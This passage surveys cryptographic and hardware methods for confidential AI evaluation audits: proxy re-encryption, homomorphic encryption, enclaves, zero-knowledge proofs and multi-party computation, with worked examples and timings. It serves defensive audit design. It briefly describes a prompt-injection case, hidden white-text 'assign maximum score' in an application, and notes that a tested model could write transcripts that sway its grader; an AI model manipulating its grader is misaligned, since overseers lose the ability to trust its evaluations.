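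Regrading is expensive when it needs experts, so auditors want to check as few records as possible. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) studies this problem. In an *interactive proof of proximity*, an auditor with few resources tests whether a claimed rate is close to the truth by questioning a powerful developer that it does not trust.

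Two limits, ε_c and ε_f, define how close the claimed rate must be to the true rate. If the true rate is within ε_c of the claim and the developer is honest, the auditor must accept with probability at least 2/3. If it is more than ε_f away, the auditor must accept with probability at most 1/3, whatever the developer does. There is no guarantee between the two limits. Repeating the proof reduces both kinds of error. For a gap g = ε_f − ε_c, the developer makes on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g.

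Couteau and colleagues prove that no proof of this kind can use fewer checks, apart from constant factors. They also point out that these bounds are reached by spot-checking, where the developer hands over all its labels and the auditor checks a few at random. The protocol above works this way, and its 300 checks for a gap g of one percentage point equal 3/g.

Their improvement spares the developer from sending every label. In the version for graders who disagree, the developer claims a total of 200 successes, then says how many are in each half of the archive. The auditor checks that the two numbers add up to 200 and picks a half at random, in proportion to its size. The developer splits that half in the same way, and after about 14 rounds this descent reaches a single transcript, which the auditor grades. If the true total is 300, the developer has to understate a count somewhere, and each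 descent exposes a false claim with probability at least 1%. About 300 descents then give a 95% chance of catching it. The saving hardly matters for an archive this small, since 10,000 yes-or-no labels fit into 1,250 bytes.

This version accepts a limited number of mismatches, but the gap must be more than twice the average disagreement between graders. With a gap of one percentage point, the graders must disagree on fewer than 0.5% of transcripts on average. The constants in the proof are also large. For an error of 5%, the paper's formula requires about 13,000 checks even if the graders never disagree, which is more than the number of transcripts. The results show how the amount of work grows, but they don't yet provide a practical procedure for an audit of this size.

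A larger saving is possible when a program generates the test questions. The parties fix the model, the generator and the grading rules. A public random value, such as a lottery result or the output of a beacon, then determines which questions the generator produces. The developer runs the model on them once, and any number of auditors can check the results with about 1/g evaluations each. To cover k grading rules with an error of at most δ from the draw, the shared set needs 8 ln(2k/δ)/g² questions. For one rule, a 5% error and a gap g of one percentage point, that is about 295,000 questions. With 10,000 questions, the gap is about 5.4 points. Couteau and colleagues note that a rate near zero can need fewer questions, so a calculation for rates around 2% should give a better figure.

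This arrangement also makes omissions easier to detect, because anyone can work out which questions belong in the set. The developer could still run the same question repeatedly and keep the best answer, unless the public value also fixes the model's random choices. Publishing the questions makes them unreliable for testing later models, which could train on them, although the model under audit can't have done so.

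The guarantee covers only the model, generator and grading rule that the parties fixed, and any update to these requires a new proof. It applies to generated questions, which may differ from real use. If the probability of any event can differ by up to one percentage point between generated and real questions, a proven rate of 2% means only that the real rate is at most 3%. The paper gives no way to measure that difference. When the questions must come from real users, each auditor must collect on the order of 1/g² fresh samples, unless the claimed rate is close to 0 or 1. None of these protocols encrypts anything. A proxy could deliver the few transcripts each auditor needs, but that would again be a new combination.

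### Computing a result that the auditor can read

An auditor that must not see any transcripts can receive a number computed from the encrypted data. *Homomorphic encryption* allows such computation, and the 1998 re-encryption scheme is enough for a small demonstration. Represent a success by g¹ = 2 and a failure by g⁰ = 1, and encrypt three labels for the owner, whose secret is a = 3:

- success, with k = 4: (9, 2)
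- success, with k = 2: (8, 18)
- failure, with k = 3: (8, 6)

Multiplying the first parts modulo 23 gives 1, and multiplying the second parts gives 9. The product (1, 9) encrypts 2 × 2 × 1 = 2², whose exponent is the number of successes. The proxy raises 9 to the power of its re-encryption key, 9, to get 2, and sends (1, 2) to the auditor. The auditor raises 2 to the power 9 to get the mask, 6, and divides 1 by 6 to get 4, which is 2². The auditor learns that two attempts succeeded, but not which two.

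The proxy could use the same re-encryption key on each label separately, so the developer has to trust it to convert only the total. The auditor must also be unable to request many different totals, because the difference between the total for 10,000 transcripts and the total for 9,999 of them reveals the label of the one left out.

A more basic problem is that the developer supplied the labels, so the auditor learns nothing from adding them up under encryption that wasn't already in the attestation. The method becomes useful when another party contributes secret data. Suppose an evaluator has a test of dangerous knowledge with 10,000 yes-or-no questions and wants to keep the correct answers secret, while the developer wants to keep the model's answers secret. If x is the model's answer and y the correct one, each 0 or 1, then 1 − x − y + 2xy is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. A server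 could compute this for every question under encryption and add up the results.

The two parties would encrypt their data under different keys, which requires *multi-key* homomorphic encryption. Normally, everyone who contributed data must then help decrypt the result. Yasuda and colleagues, in *Multi-key Homomorphic Proxy Re-Encryption* (2018), removed this requirement by letting a proxy convert the result so that one recipient can decrypt it alone. The survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) describes the same use for a person who computes on someone else's encrypted data in a cloud. In an audit, the developer could go offline after uploading its data, and could not see the score before deciding whether to release it.

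In the 2018 scheme, a proxy and a recipient who collude may recover the data owner's secret key. Nakashima, Sugizaki and colleagues make this harder in *Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Threshold Re-Encryption* by using several proxies. The auditor picks a random *masking key* r for each data owner, and the owner computes s − r, where s is its secret key. Real keys are long polynomials, but if s were 17 and r were 5, the result would be 12, which the owner might split among three proxies as 3, 4 and 5. Each proxy applies its share to the encrypted result and adds random noise to hide information about the keys. The auditor adds up the replies and completes the decryption with r. All the proxies and the auditor would have to collude to recover the secret key by computing 12 + 5 = 17.

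The security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol, even if they try to learn more than they should, so it doesn't cover a server that returns a false score. In theory, the noise should grow exponentially with the desired level of security, but to keep the scheme efficient, Nakashima and colleagues used a much smaller fixed amount in their tests, as the software library OpenFHE does.

In those tests, with data from two parties on one processor core, multiplying two encrypted values took about 2.3 seconds and re-encrypting a result took a quarter of a second, excluding network delays. Running 10,000 multiplications one at a time would take about six and a half hours, so re-encrypting the result would add almost nothing to the total time. The test settings allowed a chain of only five multiplications, each using the previous result, and a language model grading full encrypted transcripts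 would need vastly more. For now, this approach suits short answers and simple scores.

Here too, the auditor should not have the re-encryption key. *Proxy Reencryption*, a reply on the OpenFHE forum, warns that the recipient could use it to extract information about the owner's secret key. This is certainly true of the design with masking keys, where the recipient would only have to add r to the re-encryption key. *Proxy Re-Encryption for Encrypted Computing*, a blog post by Duality, which sells such software, claims instead that the re-encryption key can be widely shared.

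### Why the public should believe the verdict

If only the auditor reads the sample, everyone else has to trust the auditor's grading. Outsiders can check the signatures, the servers' receipts and the beacon value, and work out which 300 transcripts the auditor should have read. The verdict can also identify the exact files. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for automated audits, uses hashes to tie the auditor's final statement to the version of each file it saw. This prevents later disputes over which data the auditor used, but it doesn't show that the auditor graded the transcripts honestly or well.

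The best available check is a second auditor. The developer makes one more re-encryption key, and the new auditor grades the same 300 transcripts without seeing the earlier results. A regulator could repeat the grading years later if the storage host keeps the archive. A second audit helps only if the auditors are independent of each other and of the developer, and are free to publish a disagreement.

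For a number computed under encryption, the auditor can add a *proof of correct decryption*, which shows that the published number is what the ciphertext contains without revealing the auditor's secret key. In the small example, the auditor says that the mask is 6. Anyone can see its public key, 9, and the second part of the ciphertext, 2. If the mask is right, the same secret exponent b turns 2 into 9 and 6 into 2 (modulo 23). The auditor can prove this in three steps:

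1. It picks a random number, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8 and 6³, which is 9 modulo 23.
2. It receives a random challenge, say 4.
3. It replies with 3 + 4b modulo 11. Since b = 5, this is 23, or 1.

Anyone can check that 2¹ equals 8 × 9⁴ and that 6¹ equals 9 × 2⁴, both modulo 23. The random number hides b. An auditor that lied about the mask would have to guess the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible with numbers of realistic size. The proxy can use the same method to prove that it converted the total correctly. If the encrypted labels are public, anyone can multiply them to check the sum.

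Such a proof is much less useful for transcripts, because the public would have to read a transcript to confirm its contents, which defeats the purpose of encrypting it. The proof also doesn't require re-encryption. A developer willing to publish a total can decrypt it and prove the result without the auditor. The auditor's involvement matters when the developer might suppress an unfavourable score.

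*Publicly Auditable Functional Encryption*, by Koutsos and Papadopoulos, addresses a related problem. *Functional encryption* gives a person a key that reveals only a chosen function of the data, such as a total. In their design, an authority issues that key and publishes a commitment to it. The key holder then proves that a result came from the committed key, so outsiders can check the result without being able to decrypt anything. The proof guarantees that the result is correct for the encrypted data if the party that encrypted them was honest. Otherwise, it guarantees only that some possible data would give this result, so a developer that encrypted 10,000 invented failures would still pass.

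## Measured speed and reviewed code

Researchers and companies have timed the re-encryption step, and security firms have reviewed some of the software that performs it. However, nobody appears to have built the whole audit protocol, so there are no timings for it.

### The 2005 file-system experiment

The designers of the 2005 scheme tested it in Chefs, the encrypted file system in which a server converts wrapped data keys for authorised readers. The reader's computer and the server were in different cities, and a round trip between them took 13 milliseconds (ms). They averaged the time for each cryptographic operation over 100 runs. At the larger of two key settings, 512 bits, the server took 26.7 ms to convert a wrapped data key, and the reader took 3.4 ms to unwrap the result. At 256 bits, these steps took 8.7 ms and 1.5 ms.

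At the larger setting, each data key therefore added 13 + 26.7 + 3.4 = 43.1 ms. The hardest test was reading 1,000 one-kilobyte files. The directories had data keys too, so the server converted 1,011 keys, and the test took 44 seconds longer than in ordinary Chefs, where all readers share one key.

The designers also tried a separate data key for each block, the unit of up to 8 kilobytes in which Chefs stores data. This doubled the extra time for the small files to 87 seconds. For a single 40-megabyte file, the server had to convert 5,124 keys instead of two. At 43.1 ms each, that adds about 3 minutes 40 seconds to a download that otherwise takes less than a minute on their network. They called the delay prohibitive and did not expect owners to share parts of a file anyway. An auditor also needs whole transcripts, so one data key per transcript is the sensible choice.

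Based on the 2005 figures, converting the running example's sample of 300 transcripts would take about 13 seconds, and converting all 10,000 would take about 7 minutes, if the auditor requests them one at a time. These estimates exclude download time. If an expert spends ten minutes grading each transcript, grading the sample takes 50 hours, so the conversion time hardly matters. Similarly, when the designers compiled a large program from about 300 encrypted files, compiling took so long that re-encryption made almost no difference to the total time, even with a key for every block.

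The server could sustain about 100 conversions a second until roughly 1,000 requests were waiting. At 26.7 ms per conversion, it could do only 37 a second, so this test probably used the 256-bit setting. At 37 a second, three auditors who each requested the whole archive would occupy the server for about 13 minutes.

The hardware and key sizes are now obsolete. The server had a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, but the reader's 1.8 GHz Athlon was faster at the same operations. The designers attributed this to arithmetic routines that suited the Athlon better, so even comparing two computers running the same program can mislead.

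### Newer measurements

A scheme has *128-bit security*, the usual target today, if the best known attack on it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table compares four schemes at this level, all written in Java and run on the same 2.66 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo computer. The times are averages over 10,000 runs, and the last column is calculated by simple multiplication.

| Scheme | Encryption | Conversion | Decryption by the recipient | 10,000 conversions |
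|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1998 two-way scheme | 11.1 ms | 11.5 ms | 11.2 ms | 2 minutes |
| A two-way scheme with a weak form of CCA security | 22.5 ms | 22.3 ms | 11.9 ms | 4 minutes |
| The 2005 one-way scheme | 22.8 ms | 83.5 ms | 13.8 ms | 14 minutes |
| A one-way scheme by Libert and Vergnaud with nearly full CCA security | 155.3 ms | 386.9 ms | 443.9 ms | 64 minutes |

The first two schemes use ordinary elliptic curves, and the other two use bilinear maps, which take much longer to compute. Protection against altered ciphertexts also adds computing time. Libert and Vergnaud's scheme takes more than four times as long as the 2005 scheme to convert a key, and about 32 times as long to decrypt the result. Even so, converting and decrypting 300 data keys would take only about four minutes, so a developer has little reason to choose a weaker scheme for its speed.

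Stronger settings also make the wrapped keys longer. With the curves used in this test, a wrapped data key takes about 66 bytes in the 1998 scheme and 580 bytes in the 2005 scheme if curve points are compressed. Conversion lengthens the 2005 wrapped key to 768 bytes. Before conversion, the wrapped keys for all 10,000 transcripts would take less than 6 megabytes.

The same computer also ran two lattice-based schemes, but at different security levels, so their times don't belong in the table. NTRUReEncrypt took 1.2 ms to convert a key at a setting meant for 256-bit security. However, it works in both directions, and a colluding proxy and auditor can recover the owner's secret key. It has no security proof, though its designers also published a version with a proof of CPA security. The other scheme doesn't resist collusion either. It ran in different software at 143-bit security, and took 20.5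 ms per conversion and less than 1 ms to decrypt.

*Fast proxy re-encryption for publish/subscribe systems* (Polyakov, Rohloff and colleagues, 2017) describes two lattice schemes for sending data to many subscribers. Polyakov and colleagues consider the faster one efficient enough for small embedded devices at 100-bit security. According to a reply to jmall's question on the forum of OpenFHE, an open-source encryption library, the library now contains much improved variants of that scheme. Polyakov and colleagues proved only CPA security for the original schemes, so a developer should check what has been proved for the variant it plans to use.

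IronCore Labs' *recrypt 0.14.1* is a pairing-based library that companies can use today, and its documentation gives timings from December 2019. On a laptop with a 2.3 GHz Intel Core i9 processor, it took 7.1 ms to wrap a key, 15.1 ms to make a re-encryption key, 18.5 ms to convert a wrapped key and 22.9 ms for the recipient to unwrap it. Conversion and unwrapping would take about 12 seconds for 300 transcripts and 7 minutes for 10,000, before network delays. These times are close to the estimate from 2005 despite the newer processor, probably because recrypt uses a stronger curve and aims for CCA security.

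The library can also convert a key more than once. NCC Group's *Proxy Re-Encryption Protocol* (2018) explains that IronCore uses re-encryption to pass access from groups to users. An auditing firm could do the same, with one key pair for the firm and another for each employee, so that staff don't have to share a secret key. The second conversion took 41.3 ms and unwrapping the result took 38.6 ms.

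Conditional re-encryption limits a re-encryption key to files with certain labels. A-SIT tested its version at 128-bit security, running each operation 100 times on a PC and a phone. Decryption time stayed constant. The time to make a re-encryption key grew in proportion to the size of its policy, and conversion time grew with the number of labels that had to match. If a policy lists 300 transcript numbers as alternatives, each transcript has to match only one, so the long policy should slow down making the key, which happens once, but not the 300 conversions. This is an inference from how A-SIT's software works, because A-SIT timed only policies in which every label had to match.

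### NCC Group's review of IronCore's code

In February and March 2018, one consultant from NCC Group, a security firm, spent 15 working days reviewing the Scala version of recrypt, followed by a one-day retest in April. IronCore asked whether the elliptic curve was secure and whether the code followed the published protocol. NCC Group did not try to establish that the protocol was secure, and warned that it was fairly new and had not received extensive academic review. IronCore's commercial products were also outside the scope.

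The consultant reported six problems, and IronCore had fixed three of them by the retest. The most serious exposed the data key, an error that no security proof for the protocol would have revealed. The library picked a random group element, hashed it to obtain the data key, and encrypted the element. It also sent a hash of the element, unencrypted, as evidence that the sender knew it. Both hashes used SHA-256 on the same input, so the unencrypted hash was the data key. In an audit, the storage host could have read all 10,000 transcripts without breaking any encryption. IronCore fixed this by adding another value to the input of the second hash.

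The second problem was that the software didn't check whether the points it received lay on the right curve. An attacker could send points from a different curve, where the multiples of a point soon repeat, and try to learn the remainders when a secret key is divided by small numbers. For example, learning that a key leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and of 7 when divided by 13 rules out 38 of every 39 candidates. More remainders narrow the search further. NCC Group thought this would be hard to exploit because the attack would have to work through the bilinear map, and nobody had studied such an attack. The fix was to test each point against the curve's equation, which takes almost no time.

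The third concerned the 256-bit curve that IronCore had chosen for 128-bit security. Researchers had recently found a faster attack on curves of this kind, and NCC Group put the curve's security at about 100 bits, which reduces an attacker's work by a factor of 2²⁸, or about 270 million. NCC Group considered an attack still beyond current technology but recommended a larger curve, and IronCore added a 480-bit one. The 2019 timings are for a 256-bit curve, so a developer that wants 128-bit security should expect slower results.

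The three unfixed problems were less urgent:

- The random numbers used in signatures were slightly uneven. An attacker might recover the signing key from about four million signatures, but IronCore intended each device to make only one.
- The software didn't check that its random number source supplied enough bytes. With 16 bytes instead of 32, an attack would need only about 2⁶⁴ steps.
- The running time depended on secret values, so someone who could measure it precisely might learn parts of a key. This is most practical for an attacker whose program runs on the same machine, as can happen in a shared cloud.

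NCC Group also found that the code was much slower than necessary. Most of the time in the main part of the bilinear map went to division, and each division takes as long as 50 to 100 multiplications. IronCore rewrote this part to keep intermediate results as fractions and divide once at the end.

### Later versions, other libraries and standards

IronCore Labs reports that NCC Group later also audited the Rust version of recrypt and found that it followed the protocol correctly and did not leak secrets through its timing or memory use. Release 0.6.2 contains all the code from that audit, including the fixes. The documentation has since reached version 0.14.1, and the audit does not cover changes made after 0.6.2. In 2026, IronCore Labs still described an NCC Group audit as its most recent. After the 2018 review, Patrick Walsh of IronCore acknowledged that undiscovered flaws might remain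 in the code or its assumptions.

Umbral, from the company NuCypher, is the main open-source alternative covered by an outside review. It lets an owner split a re-encryption key among several proxies. Two consultants from Trail of Bits, another security firm, reviewed NuCypher's system and its Python library, PyUmbral, full-time from 10 May to 29 June 2018. They reported six high-severity issues. Their review also covered network servers, key storage and access policies, so the total doesn't show how many issues were in the re-encryption code.

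Umbral also has a Rust version. Its latest release, 0.11.0, dates from 1 August 2023, according to Lib.rs, a catalogue of Rust software. Docs.rs' *umbral-pre 0.11.0* was still the current documentation three years later. The library may simply have needed no changes, but a developer should find out who would fix a newly discovered fault. Lib.rs recorded 309 downloads a month and two other packages that used the library, so few outside programmers are likely to notice a fault.

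IronCore offers recrypt under the GNU Affero General Public License or a commercial licence, and lists patents on the technology. A developer should settle the terms before an independent operator builds a proxy service on the library.

No major standards body appears to have published a standard for proxy re-encryption. The symmetric ciphers and hash functions in the audit design have standards, so different companies can write compatible programs and check them against the same test values. A proxy that runs Umbral cannot convert keys the developer wrapped with recrypt. If the archive must stay readable for 20 years, the developer must keep its chosen library working that long or rewrap every data key with another.

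Even a flawless library would leave much of the audit unchecked. NCC Group's first review did not cover how a system establishes whose public key it is using. The libraries also don't draw the sample, compare transcripts with the commitment or stop the proxy from converting unselected keys. Someone would have to write software for these tasks and have it reviewed before an audit could rely on it. Fast conversion also would not help an auditor detect that the developer had left 400 successful attempts out of the archive.

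## Trials of confidential AI evaluation by other methods

A brief search in late 2026 found no published system that uses proxy re-encryption to audit AI evaluations. A longer search might find one, and companies may have private systems. Researchers have combined re-encryption with AI for another purpose. Several groups have tried other ways to test a model while hiding the test questions, users' data or the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training.

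### A neural network that answers encrypted questions

The most similar work is *ProteiNN*, which Bozdemir, Ermis and Önen of the French institute EURECOM presented in 2020. It is designed to let a company sell the use of a neural network without revealing the network to customers or to the cloud server that runs it. The customers' data also stay secret. In the paper's example, a hospital sends an encrypted heartbeat recording and learns which type of irregular rhythm the patient has.

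The server uses homomorphic encryption, which requires the network and the recording to be encrypted under the same key. A trusted third party therefore creates a key pair, and the company and the hospital both encrypt with the public key. The server applies the encrypted network to the encrypted recording. The company then uses a re-encryption key from the third party to convert the encrypted result for the hospital. The third party can stay offline during this work, and the company can refuse to convert results for customers it has not authorised.

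In an AI evaluation, the developer would take the company's role, and an evaluator with secret test questions would take the hospital's. The evaluator could get the model's answers without revealing the questions, which ordinary re-encryption doesn't allow. But the developer would act as the proxy, so it could stop the test at any question. The third party's secret key would also decrypt both the model and the questions. ProteiNN wouldn't help an auditor check the 10,000 existing transcripts, because it converts newly computed answers, not stored records.

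Bozdemir and colleagues add random masks so that no two of the three parties can combine their knowledge to read the third's data. One of these steps appears to contain an error. The server applies the network M to the input I plus a mask r′, and the company later subtracts M(r′) to get M(I). This works only if M is linear. If M squares its input, an input of 3 and a mask of 2 give 5² − 2² = 21 instead of 9. The network in their test squares the values in its middle layer, so the protocol as printed would not return the right answer. Their accuracy figure of 96.34% doesn't show that the protocol works, because it comes from an earlier paper on the same network.

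The network was tiny, with 16 inputs, 38 values in its middle layer and 16 outputs. One classification took 26.3 seconds, of which re-encryption took 0.03 seconds. At that rate, answering 10,000 questions one at a time would take about three days. When the company ran its own unencrypted network on an encrypted input, the calculation took 1.8 seconds, even on a slower computer, so most of the 26.3 seconds went to hiding the network from the server.

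### A safety check in which the user keeps the key

In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (October 2026), Luo, Ma and colleagues reported a much faster encrypted check that needs much less computation. They studied AI agents, programs that act for a user through *tool calls*, such as sending an email. An outside service could check each call before it takes effect, but the service would normally have to see the user's instructions, the email and the agent's earlier actions.

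Their system, SealCall, splits the check between the service and a *controller*, a program the user trusts. The controller turns the instructions, the proposed call and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The service holds similar encrypted lists for calls known to be unsafe. It computes how closely the new list resembles each of them and returns the encrypted similarities. The controller decrypts these and blocks the call if the highest is above a set threshold.

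For example, suppose the new list is (0.6, 0.8) and the unsafe lists are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.96 for the first unsafe list and 0.6 for the second. With a threshold of 0.9, the controller blocks the call. In the main speed test, the lists had 256 numbers, and the service compared each new list with 16 unsafe examples.

The controller holds the secret key, so the auditing service learns neither the call nor the verdict. This suits users who want protection from their own agent's mistakes, because they have no reason to misreport the result to themselves. A developer defending a safety attestation has a reason to misreport, and if it held the key, it could report a better score than the one it decrypted. Converting the encrypted score so that an independent auditor could decrypt it would prevent this.

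SealCall also doesn't hide the service's examples from the controller. A controller that submits (1, 0) gets back the first number of every example, and submitting (0, 1) returns the second. Luo and colleagues accept this because they trust the controller, but an evaluator that wants to keep its tests secret from a developer would need another protocol.

In a test on 1,252 tool calls from public benchmarks, 535 of them unsafe, SealCall reached an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of unsafe calls that the system catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect system scores 1. At that setting, SealCall wrongly blocked 11% of the safe calls. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.91 on the same data. It was also faster under encryption, taking 0.043 seconds per check compared with SealCall's 0.176.

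A harder test kept the proposed call the same and changed only the user's permission, such as who was allowed to receive a file. Each of 80 scenarios required four decisions, and SealCall never got all four right. Encryption did not change the decision in any of 760 comparisons across several scoring methods, although SealCall's scoring took about 9,000 times as long with it.

Scoring 10,000 transcripts at 0.176 seconds each would take about half an hour. But a resemblance to known examples is weak evidence that an attempt at a dangerous task succeeded, and the developer could submit numbers that don't match its transcripts. Luo and colleagues also assume that the service follows the protocol, since a dishonest service could return a false score.

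### Tests inside secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Data arrive encrypted, and the processor decrypts them only inside the enclave. Because it works on decrypted data, it can run a large model at nearly normal speed. Before anyone sends data, the processor produces a *hardware attestation*, a signed report of which program the enclave is running. The data owner can compare this report with the program they approved.

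Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI). GPT-2, an openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's own models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret tests. The enclave combined an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with an AMD processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The evaluation had four steps:

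1. A researcher studied invented stand-ins for the model and the dataset.
2. The researcher used these to write the evaluation program, and submitted it with rules for what could go in and come out.
3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the program, and could check the enclave's attestation.
4. The enclave received the model and the data over encrypted channels, ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

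The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the program and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The parties spent the rest writing and approving the program, a step they cannot safely skip because a malicious program could print the model's weights as its "result". Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% from the graphics processor's protection, but a trial on five rows of data is too small to show much about the overhead of a large evaluation. Because the model and the data were both public, the trial tested the procedure but not whether the enclave could protect a valuable secret.

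The participants still had to trust the processor makers and the services, run by Nvidia and Microsoft, that checked the attestations. Trask and colleagues note that earlier enclaves had weaknesses, including *side channels*, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as how long a calculation takes. They warn that large groups of processors could leak information through the timing of messages between them. The researcher could not see the model's weights but could see its full design, which a company might not accept for its own models.

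Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026, calling it the world's first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and describes two evaluations in enclaves on Google Cloud. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. Unlike proxy re-encryption, this arrangement protected both sides' secrets.

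Google DeepMind describes the enclave as a cryptographic "box", but the secrecy depends on hardware as well as on cryptography. Google owns both the developer and the cloud service, with no independent operator in between, so it would have been well placed to read the evaluators' prompts if the hardware's protection had failed. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so the trial does not show how well the method works when a model runs on many processors at once. OpenMined gives no timings in its announcement.

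Both trials ran new tests. To audit its 10,000 existing transcripts this way, a developer would have to load them into the enclave, and the parties would have to agree on a grading program or let an auditor read some of the transcripts.

### A signed record of each test

An enclave can also produce evidence for an auditor to check later. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) presents a design for a public agency that uses a language model to help score funding applications. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. Applicants may still want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it had declared.

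For each application, the enclave signs an "attested evaluation bundle" containing the time, the model's output and three hashes: one of the original document, one of the cleaned-up text the model received, and one of the model and its scoring rules. An outside checker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the third hash matches the approved version. The attestation must include a random number that the checker has just chosen, which prevents the agency from presenting an old attestation as a new one.

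The cleaning step defends against *prompt injection*, in which a document contains hidden instructions to the model. An applicant might write "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page. The agency's software removes invisible text and logs anything suspicious. Since this happens outside the enclave, an auditor with the original document would have to repeat the cleaning and compare the hashes. A developer that uses a language model to grade its safety tests needs a similar precaution, because the tested model wrote the transcripts and could have included text that sways the grader.

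If each test ran in an enclave, the signed record could link the transcript to its question, the exact model and the grading rules. Such records would help show which model wrote the 10,000 transcripts, which a commitment alone cannot do.

The record would not show that the grading was correct, a limit stated in the design. It would show that the archive is complete only if the enclave numbered every test and the developer could not reset the count.

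### Proofs about hidden models and data

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It doesn't require special hardware or an auditor who can see the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a two-stage system that uses these proofs.

In the first stage, a company publishes commitments to its training data and to the finished model's weights, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. In the second, someone asks a question that a program can answer, such as whether any training image closely resembles a copyright holder's work. The company computes the answer and proves that it comes from the same data and weights.

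To make such a proof, the company has to express the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Ordinary division with rounding isn't available there. To divide a by c, the company supplies the rounded answer b and a remainder r, and the proof confirms that

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 7 divided by 2, the left side is 14 + 2 = 16. Since 16 = 4 × 4 + 0, the answer is b = 4, which is 3.5 rounded to the nearest whole number (halves round up). An earlier method always rounded down and would have given 3. These small errors add up over millions of operations. Rounding to the nearest whole number raised the accuracy of three image-recognition models by 10 to 11 percentage points.

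Proofs are slow to make and quick to check. For one training step on one image, making the proof took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits from cloud-computing prices:

| Audit | What the company proves | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where one item ranks in a film recommender, from 600 or 14,979 sampled items | $0.42 or $10.59 |
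| Copyright | Whether about 1,000 training images resemble a given work | $108 |
| Changed inputs | How the recommender would behave after training on altered data, which requires training it twice | $8,456 |

According to the ZKAudit paper, the most expensive of these audits costs less than 0.1% of an average financial audit of a large American company. This comparison is too favorable to ZKAudit, because financial auditors charge mainly for people's work, while the $8,456 covers only the computing for a small model.

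ZKAudit reveals the model's design but not its weights, and it doesn't detect tampering with the training data before the company commits to them. For a safety attestation, a company could prove that at most 200 of its 10,000 hidden labels are "success", but an auditor who has the list of labels can count them. Proving that each label is correct would require a grading program inside the proof, and a grader able to judge dangerous tasks would probably be a large language model.

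In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Even where they are feasible, they don't prevent the attack described by Luck and colleagues, in which a company trains its model on the audit data.

Arc, another 2024 system, relies mainly on *multi-party computation*, in which several computers each hold random-looking shares of the data and calculate together without any of them seeing the whole. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc's design for groups such as banks that train a joint model on their customers' records. If a customer later disputes a decision, an auditor needs to know that the banks are supplying the same records and model as before.

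Arc gives the customer a receipt that contains commitments to the training data, the model and the prediction. During an audit, the owners of the data and the model enter them again as shares, and the computers check these against the receipt without revealing the data or the model. For this check, Arc treats the numbers in a dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the data (3, 5), the polynomial is g(B) = 3B + 5B², and the owner commits to g when it first uses the data.

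The check works like this, using arithmetic modulo 23:

1. The owner commits to a random mask, say 7, and the computers then choose a random value, say B = 2.
2. They calculate g(2) + 7 from the shares. Since g(2) = 6 + 20 = 26, which is 3 modulo 23, the result is 10. The mask prevents the result from revealing anything about the data.
3. The owner proves that the committed polynomial and mask also give 10.

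If the owner had entered (4, 5) this time, the computers would have got 12, and the owner could not have proved that its commitments give that value. Two different polynomials with d coefficients and no constant term agree at no more than d values of B. If the prime is hundreds of bits long, they will almost certainly differ at a random value of B.

The largest model tested was a version of the language model BERT with 85 million parameters. Lycklama and colleagues estimated that one round of further training on 2,500 examples would take 5.4 days under multi-party computation, even if the computers shared a fast local network and all followed the protocol. Arc's checks would add only 11 minutes, compared with 1.1 days for checks based on a standard hash function. The customer's receipt took up 720 bytes. The training itself is therefore the slow part, and models with tens of billions of parameters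 are hundreds of times larger than the BERT model tested.

Arc can also identify a participant that sabotages an audit. This would be valuable when a developer has reason to stop an audit that is going badly, since the developer could not pass off its refusal as a technical fault. The method still requires enough of the computers to be honest, which in the tested version means at least two of the three.

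### How the methods compare

| Method | Who sees the unencrypted data | Is the computation proved? | What the parties must trust | Can a person read the transcripts? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy re-encryption | The owner and the auditor | No, the auditor regrades the records | The proxy not to collude, and the auditor not to leak | Yes | Seconds to convert 300 data keys, then hours of expert reading |
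| Secure enclave | The program in the enclave, and whoever receives its output | No, but an attestation identifies the program | The hardware, its maker and the approved program | Only if the parties allow it | Under 5% extra computing in the cited figure, plus time to approve the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof (ZKAudit) | The company that owns the data | Yes | The cryptography, and the data the company chose to commit to | No | $0.42 to $8,456 for small models |
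| Multi-party computation (Arc) | Nobody sees all of it | The computers check each other | Enough of the computers to be honest | No | Days of computing for an 85-million-parameter model |
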